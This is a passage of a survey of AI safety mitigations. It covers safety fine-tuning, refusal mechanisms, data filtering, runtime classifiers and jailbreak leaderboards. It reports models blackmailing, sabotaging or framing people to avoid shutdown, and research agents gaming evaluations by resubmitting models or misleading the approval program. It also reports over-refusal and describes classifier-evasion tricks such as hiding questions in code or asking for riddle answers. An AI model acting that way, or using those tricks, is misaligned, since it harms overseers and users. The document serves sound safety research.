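| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
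| Qwen, pretrained only | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

These results show why the starting model has to be the same. On StrongREJECT, training with reasoning cut Gemma's failure rate from 72.1% to 7.9%, while plain imitation cut it only to 31.0%. Qwen reached 7.4% with plain imitation, but it had started at 33.3%. Comparing only the 7.9% and 7.4% results could therefore hide the benefit of reasoning.

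For all three models, preference training gave the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak, and plain imitation gave the highest rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts). Training with reasoning had a less consistent effect on over-refusal. Gemma trained this way refused almost no harmless prompts, while Llama refused 42.8% of them, so a developer couldn't use the over-refusal rate of one model to predict that of another.

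The data were not fully matched either. The imitation arms used 20,000 prompts, including 16,000 ordinary harmless requests. The preference arm needed pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from a safety dataset. A model that sees mostly safety examples may well learn to refuse more, whatever the method. Only the second arm had help from a larger model, GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning for that arm.

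Nguyen, Dras and Naseem then looked at how each model computes a refusal. They ran 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each model and subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other. The result is a *refusal direction*, a pattern of activation that separates requests the model tends to refuse from those it tends to answer. In all three models, the directions produced by imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the one produced by reasoning.

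They also used activation patching to locate the parts of each model that cause a refusal. This technique copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into its run on another and measures how much the tendency to refuse changes. In Llama trained by imitation, one *attention head*, a component that moves information between words, strongly suppressed refusal. When Llama was trained with reasoning, the largest effect came from a late *MLP* layer, which processes each position separately. When it was trained on preferences, the effect was spread over many such layers. Gemma and Qwen followed different patterns, so where refusal happened depended on both the training method and the model.

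These differences matched some differences in behaviour. Llama and Gemma trained by imitation were especially vulnerable to role play and other changes of wording. Qwen was less vulnerable to those but still vulnerable to encoded requests, so an attack test with few encoded requests would overstate its resistance to attacks.

Based on these results and earlier work, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem propose three properties that good safety training should have. Refusal should not depend on a few parts of the model that an attacker could disable. Strengthening refusal should not damage the model's other abilities. Developers should be able to correct a fault with a small, local change. None of the three methods had all these properties.

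The evidence on the last two comes from *steering*, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's activations while it runs. In Llama, steering quickly destroyed general ability. The imitation-trained version's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. In Gemma, accuracy barely changed, and steering the preference-trained version away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% with little increase in attack success. Steering a single attention head didn't work reliably in either model.

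The study set no numerical threshold for passing any of its three criteria, so its finding that nothing met all three is less decisive than it sounds. It also left out methods such as RLHF, in which the model generates new answers throughout training. Small differences in the results may be noise, because 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same trained Gemma. The finding that different methods build refusal differently is better supported, because part of it appeared in all three models.

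### Teaching the action or the reason

The training data can matter as much as the algorithm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the examples it learned from. They started from an earlier Anthropic study in which models, placed in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chat, and the team concluded that this training hadn't carried over to situations where the model acts on its own with tools.

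Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the scenarios, so its pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them.

The team generated thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant had an opportunity to misbehave, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

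The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to consider its values and act openly. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts but explained why more often in the second, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation unusually well. Training on the best version of the second set cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (word fragments) cut it to about 1%.

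A third kind of data looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution but takes no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from the 85 million. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that it cut the rate "to zero", but their later measurements imply about 1%.

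The quality of the advice in the training conversations mattered more than the fact that they were about ethics. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as the original model.

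Training on near-copies of the test and training on advice led to similar scores on the three scenarios, but they generalised differently. On a broader automated assessment, training on near-copies didn't reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Anthropic saw something similar in its products. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment on Sonnet 4 is better evidence because the two products also differ in other ways.

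The team also tried teaching the constitution through documents instead of conversations, using synthetic articles about Claude's principles and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but with a large enough set the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is for blackmail alone, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% average above. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. That round used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last through long training on coding or other work.

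### Ten failures and 1,601 training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose and try 1,601 training methods. A human team can try only a few in a controlled experiment. The methods targeted ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page). For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every method had the same limit of about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

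Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 40% on a safety benchmark and reaches 70%, it has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. For each failure they took the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gets

$$(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2)^{1/3} \approx 0.43$$

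A method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero, however well it does on the others. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

#### Tests the agents hadn't trained for

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one further benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones separately with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. In Petri, one model invents a situation and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation.

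The deception method did less well in the audit than on the benchmarks. It closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but in three-turn audits, where 1 is the best possible score, its score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or about 28% of the possible improvement. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well in the audit as the winner. The benchmark and audit results agreed better for prompt injection, where the winner closed 79% of the benchmark gap and its audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

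The methods also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues moved the deception method from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, which is 4.5 times the size. They moved the power-seeking method from Llama 3B to Phi 14B, which is 4.7 times the size, the largest ratio of the ten. This second move tested a change of model family as well as size. Anthropic's pages give the ratio as 4.5 in one place and up to 4.7 in another, and both figures are correct.

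#### What made methods succeed

One set of runs on sycophancy comes close to a direct comparison of training methods. When the agents could use only imitation, their best result closed 4.5% of the gap with data they designed and 6.0% with public data. Adding a technique that trains the model towards the full word probabilities of a better-behaved copy of itself raised the best result to 18.7%. With no restriction on method, the agents reached 26.4%. The training objective mattered much more than the choice of data here, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

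Training for a single benchmark did little to improve results on others. One method closed 70.9% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark that its agents could see, but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it made the model worse on another. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark also had average gains close to zero on other benchmarks.

The easiest way for a model to look safe was still to refuse everything. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In a larger run on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring method for over-refusal. Without that check, the best safety score would have been 48.0 instead of 21.6.

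The check on general ability was much looser. It used 200 test prompts, too few to detect a drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods therefore passed, even though they made models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

#### Cheating and selection

After the runs, a monitoring model searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. They found cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved proposals (some cases involved more than one of these). One of the resubmitted models reached the top three, but none of the 39 methods became a reported result. The count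 includes only cheating that the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might hide it better.

Even honest selection can inflate a score, much as resubmission can. The reported winner is the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably had some luck on the test. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals by six human researchers. Selection affects this comparison too, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people submitted theirs without feedback.

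In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this same audit score, which gave it an advantage over Anthropic's ordinary training. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it doesn't show that those examples could replace the full training process.

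### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments briefly trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A recipe that works on one model can fail even on another of about the same size. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an earlier automated agent that fixed sycophancy well in Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, they had to use 85% of the training data to preserve general ability, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. When they reused the Qwen settings in a simpler comparison method, Llama's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning dropped from 46% to 12%.

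Longer training could also change the ranking. DPO looked weak after 100 updates but competitive after 800. A 30-minute limit favours methods that work quickly. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now train their most capable models.

Developers also tend to test methods that they invented or already use. Dineen and colleagues designed QA-LIGN and also chose the settings for the DPO model they compared it with. They note that smaller batches might have made the DPO model safer but would have made it less helpful. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested changes to the company's own training, mostly with its own evaluations. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, at Macquarie University, had less at stake because other researchers had invented the methods they compared. A developer's stake in a method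 doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent team might have tuned the losing method more thoroughly.

Direct replications would help to settle the matter, but there are few. *A3* comes close to one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on another team's published data for reducing sycophancy, and the model became more sycophantic. However, they used settings chosen for their own data, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the data.

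Even studies that look alike can be hard to compare. Dineen and colleagues applied preference training to Llama 3.1 8B, as did Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, and both teams tested the results on StrongREJECT with the same model as judge. Attack success ended at 25.8% in the first study, after the longer run, and at 1.2% in the second. But one team began with an uncensored assistant and the other with a pretrained model, and they used different preference algorithms, training prompts, versions of the test and prompts for measuring over-refusal. The two studies therefore can't show whether the second model is safer because of its training method or these other differences.

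## Experiments on filtering training data and live conversations

Researchers filter training data before the model exists, so a controlled test requires pretraining at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Testing a runtime filter takes much less compute, because researchers can switch it off and send the same requests again.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

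In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether filtering could keep them from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured this knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about related but less dangerous topics. WMDP comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

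The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from those documents, and a program searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. This search flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

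O'Brien and colleagues compared three versions of the model, each trained on 550 billion tokens:

- The *baseline* learned from the unfiltered text.
- The *strong filter* version learned only from documents that the keyword search had not flagged.
- The *weak filter* version used the same keyword search for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more specialised text, the classifier had the final say.

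In that last stage, the keyword search flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier rejected 4.96%, so the classifier labelled nearly half of what the strong filter removed as harmless.

The raw test score could hardly separate knowledge from test-taking tricks. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models only far enough to reach about 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. For a second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

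The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored below the baseline but above models treated with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

Outside biology, the filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers also tested the models on high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Those are the subjects in which a filter is most likely to remove something a vaccine researcher needs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether filtering would hinder such work.

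### Tamper resistance

*Tamper resistance* is how well a mitigation survives further training or other changes to the model's weights. It matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and retrain the model and the developer can't recall the copies, as the University of Oxford notes in its account of the study. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered out text about hazardous biology when it trained its own open-weight model.

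If a model runs only on a company's servers, outsiders can send it prompts but can't change its weights. Tamper resistance then adds little protection, unless the company lets customers fine-tune the model or someone steals it. Tampering tests can still help show whether such a model has a capability. A refusal may only hide the capability, but if extensive retraining fails to bring it out, the model probably never had it.

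O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two GPUs. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred updates, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

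In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept that 10,000 updates is not very many. Anyone who can run 100 updates can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the real obstacle to be a shortage of good training data, because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to build and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. That obstacle would shrink once one group shared its collection with others.

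The experiment's filter, attack and test were also more closely related than usual, because the keywords, fine-tuning text and questions all came from the WMDP project. A filter might do worse against dangerous knowledge that its designers hadn't collected examples of.

#### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but both they and the baseline did well when the prompt included the relevant one. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the model's use of the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

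The test probably overstates how much an attacker gains. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the abstract, which means a model only had to find the answer in a short passage. Planning an experiment from many papers is much harder, and nobody tested whether the filtered models could do it. The researchers also note that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the same tool without the model.

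#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology text. O'Brien and colleagues cite two experiments in which models pretrained without harmful text, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to attack than models pretrained with it. They suspect that filtering works better against technical knowledge because such knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model can be rude, or willing to help with a crime, without any particular fact, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

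This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, data filtering can't replace RLHF or constitutional AI, because those methods shape behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* couldn't test whether filtering can replace them, because its models weren't trained to follow instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the model on false biology, rather than only filtering out accurate material. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This did little to slow fine-tuning attacks, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they learned enough vocabulary from the false biology to guess well.

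### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered documents. On WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

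$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The same result is a drop of 2.9 percentage points between two models that both had little of the relevant knowledge. General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss, although the results for mathematics were noisier. The team reported these figures for one filter threshold out of several and didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

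The team first scored six types of classifier on synthetic documents, using F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that really are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training text, so the team tried using it as a second check after the small model, but the small model alone worked best. Surprisingly, models pretrained on text filtered by both did slightly better on the weapons questions than models pretrained with no filtering.

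Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents. A filter's accuracy at sorting documents poorly predicted what the model knew after training. Comparing data filters therefore requires pretraining models on the data they produce, which is one reason such comparisons are rare.

### Making the removal reversible

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from all of a model's users, including those with good reasons to want it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to confine sensitive knowledge to parts of the model that a developer can delete. They did this work at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

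The GRAM method adds a small module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model is pretrained on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but training mostly updates the module. On ordinary text, the modules are usually off, but one is occasionally switched on at random so that the model works well with modules on or off. After training, a developer can delete the virology module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

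The researchers tested this on models with 800 million parameters. The training data contained about 16 billion general tokens and 40 million for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on it. One GRAM model could imitate five separately filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute. The removal held up well against malicious fine-tuning, whereas an unlearning method applied to an already trained model lost most of its effect under the same attack. GRAM's results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

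GRAM beat data filtering when the team hid the labels on half of the training data. A filter can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, so the paper stays in the general text. GRAM keeps all its modules on for unlabelled text, so the virology module still learns most of the virology. This could be an advantage, because no classifier labels everything correctly. But a classifier is likely to miss unusual documents more often than typical ones, and the researchers leave that kind of error to future work.

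Roland and colleagues measure removal by comparing each model with one of the same size trained on all the data. By this measure, removal works better in larger models, but they still have more virology knowledge afterward than the smaller ones do, and a would-be attacker cares about the absolute level. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products.

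### Two systems behind one set of figures

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a subject. Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, reasoning that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check what the user wrote and another to check the model's answer word by word, so that it could stop the answer partway through. The best-known results come from two different versions:

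| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People, for about 4,700 hours | Prepared prompts, including 5,681 of unfamiliar kinds |
| Result | Nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers |
| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was therefore unusable as a product, and no people tried to break the usable version in this study. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

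The human test was a bounty programme with 183 active participants and prizes of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, but nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six. A study that defined a universal jailbreak as at least seven answers out of ten would have counted those nine as successes. However, Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had often gamed the automatic grader with very long answers or reworded a question until it was nearly innocent.

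The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different defences in place. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Most published figures lack this kind of comparison with a baseline. But the participants had written these prompts to get past a model that already had safety training, so the drop from 16% to 14% doesn't show what that training does against plain requests.

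The choice of prompts also explains why a safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 14% of attacks in one test and a newer version failed on 86% in the automated test. For the automated test, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on an unguarded model and used a different grading rule, so neither figure measures the model's safety in general.

### The successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful question through a piece of computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in riddles or code words that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard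 science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, so a successful jailbreak may still produce poor advice.

The new system reads the question and answer together. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores. In tests on saved jailbreaks, two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. This difference makes a second layer worth adding.

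The probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old classifiers. If the old classifiers still added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, human testers found one vulnerability that let them get detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.005 for the new system. No attack on the new system worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust system they tested.

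One success is very little to base a rate on. If the new system were exactly as weak as the old one, testers would expect to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding no more than one would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although testers build on whatever worked before, which makes the evidence weaker still. Who does the testing matters as well. An intermediate version of the system had no universal jailbreak in the bounty programme, but expert testers outside it found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

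To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic during December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, including any harmful ones it was right to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own tests the older design refused only 0.073%. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs little compute.

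### Specialised filters against general models

Anthropic doesn't make its classifiers public, so Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, couldn't include them in an independent comparison. They tested five filters that developers could buy or download, and compared them with general language models that simply had to say whether a request was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain requests, some harmful and some not, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with codes, stories or other jailbreaks. These are some of the results, as percentages:

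| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised ones caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 0.7 |
| NeMo (filter) | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 |
| Lakera Guard (filter) | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 |
| LangKit (filter) | 23.6 | 54.9 | 6.3 |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 |
| LLM Guard (filter) | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 |

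(The paper's own summary swaps the headings of the two detection columns, as its breakdown by type of harm makes clear.)

LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plain harmful requests. It had apparently learned to detect the form of a jailbreak rather than harmful content, and it also missed some disguised requests, such as those in simple encodings. Used alone, such a filter would do almost nothing to stop someone who asks plainly. It could still help as a second layer on a model that reliably refuses plain requests, but BELLS doesn't test that combination.

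Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialised design. The results for the strongest general models support this, but general models and filters overlap. NeMo, the best of the filters, is a general model (GPT-3.5) with elaborate instructions, and its overall score is indistinguishable from that of Mistral Large, the weakest general model in the ranking. GPT-4, the top scorer, also had an advantage because the researchers had used it to produce the first labels, though people then checked the harmful and borderline ones.

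The models often answered requests that they had classed as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. Asking a model to judge a request before answering it might therefore prevent many failures with little extra computation. All these models are now old, and BELLS covers only single requests, not the model's answers or longer conversations.

### Predicting how good a probe will be

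Probes use a general model's abilities for screening and need little compute. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether developers can predict a probe's quality before building it. They trained probes on 20 models, using 32 to one million labelled examples, for six tasks that included spotting harmful requests, jailbreaks and false statements. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, which kept the tasks difficult.

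They measured error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a useless probe has an error of 0.5 and a perfect one has an error of 0. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the lowest error a probe could reach depended on the model's size $N$, in billions of parameters:

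$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14%. With $D$ labelled examples, the error was approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Larger models need fewer labels to get close to their best result. The same pattern held for other tasks and model families, although the constants varied. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

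That is useful for deciding how many labels to collect, but AUROC is a poor guide to whether a probe is good enough to deploy. It averages over all possible thresholds, which can mislead because a runtime filter has to work at very low false-positive rates. The best Qwen2.5 probe for true and false statements had an error of 0.056. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, and a developer set it to flag only 0.05% of the negative cases, the probe would catch about 15% of the positive ones. Real harmful and harmless requests may be easier to tell apart than these matched pairs.

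### Why tiny error rates still matter

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes even a very accurate filter wrong most of the time when it blocks something. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so the share of blocked requests that were actually harmful is

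$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the share of blocks that are correct. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut wrongful blocks to about one in 105,000 legitimate requests, roughly a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

By the same arithmetic, the 2025 prototype would refuse about 4.4 million of 10 million requests, while its usable successor would add about 38,000 refusals. Even at the low false-positive rate it had on BELLS, 1.5%, GPT-4 would wrongly flag about 150,000. Real traffic contains more everyday requests than BELLS does, so the true number could be quite different.

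Five thousand wrongful blocks may be justified if one of the 95 harmful requests could have led to a serious attack, but may not be if most were idle curiosity. The wrongful blocks also fall unevenly across subjects. If only 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern biology or chemistry, and all the wrongful blocks fall on those, one in 20 people with a legitimate question about these subjects gets turned away. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions than for traffic in general.

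A developer can reduce the damage from false flags by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal. The low-compute probe in Anthropic's newer system flags about 5.5% of traffic. Blocking all of that traffic would be intolerable, but a flag there only triggers a closer look. Suspending every flagged account would be far worse than blocking a message, since about 98% of the flagged requests in the example are innocent.

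### What each kind of filter covers

Unlike a runtime filter, training data filtering protects a model wherever it runs and doesn't have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in runtime filtering.

Runtime filters can screen information that the user supplies, because they process the prompt as well as the answer. They can also catch harmful requests that need no special knowledge, such as a request for a threatening letter, if the developer's rules cover them. When a new danger appears, a developer can rewrite the rules and train a new classifier without pretraining the model again.

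None of these experiments tested a data filter and a runtime filter on the same model against the same attackers. The result of such a test would depend on the mix of attackers. Suppose a data filter stops 90% of people who download a model and fine-tune it, but only 10% of people who use the company's service and paste in the missing information. Suppose also that a runtime filter stops none of the downloaders and 95% of the service users. If a quarter of the attackers are downloaders, the data filter stops 30% of all attackers and the runtime filter stops 71%. If three-quarters are downloaders, the data filter stops 70% and the runtime filter stops 24%.

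## Attack tests that compare companies' deployed systems

Anyone with an account can send requests to AI companies' deployed systems, so outside testers can compare them without being able to retrain the models or inspect their internals. Testers send the same harmful requests to several companies' systems, using the same attacks, and count the harmful answers. This compares whole products, because the tester usually sees only the final reply. A harmful request to Claude Fable 5, for example, can be stopped by a runtime filter, then by the model's trained refusals, then by a check on the answer.

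Products differ in much more than their mitigations, and a comparison between them measures the combined effect of all those differences. That effect matters to attackers choosing a product and to companies and governments deciding what to buy. But without a baseline, the comparison doesn't show how much harm RLHF, constitutional AI or any filter prevented.

### Four products under 1,500 attacks

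In July 2026, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of how companies' deployed systems respond to attacks. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used each company's programming interface (API), as a paying developer would, and tested only chat, with no tools or agent software.

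The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

The team built the attacks by combining 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. It drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) chose another 500.

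Trying every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million conversations for the four models, so the team eliminated weak attacks early. For each model and subject, an attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
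|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | about $58 | about $278 | above $14,000 | above $14,000 |

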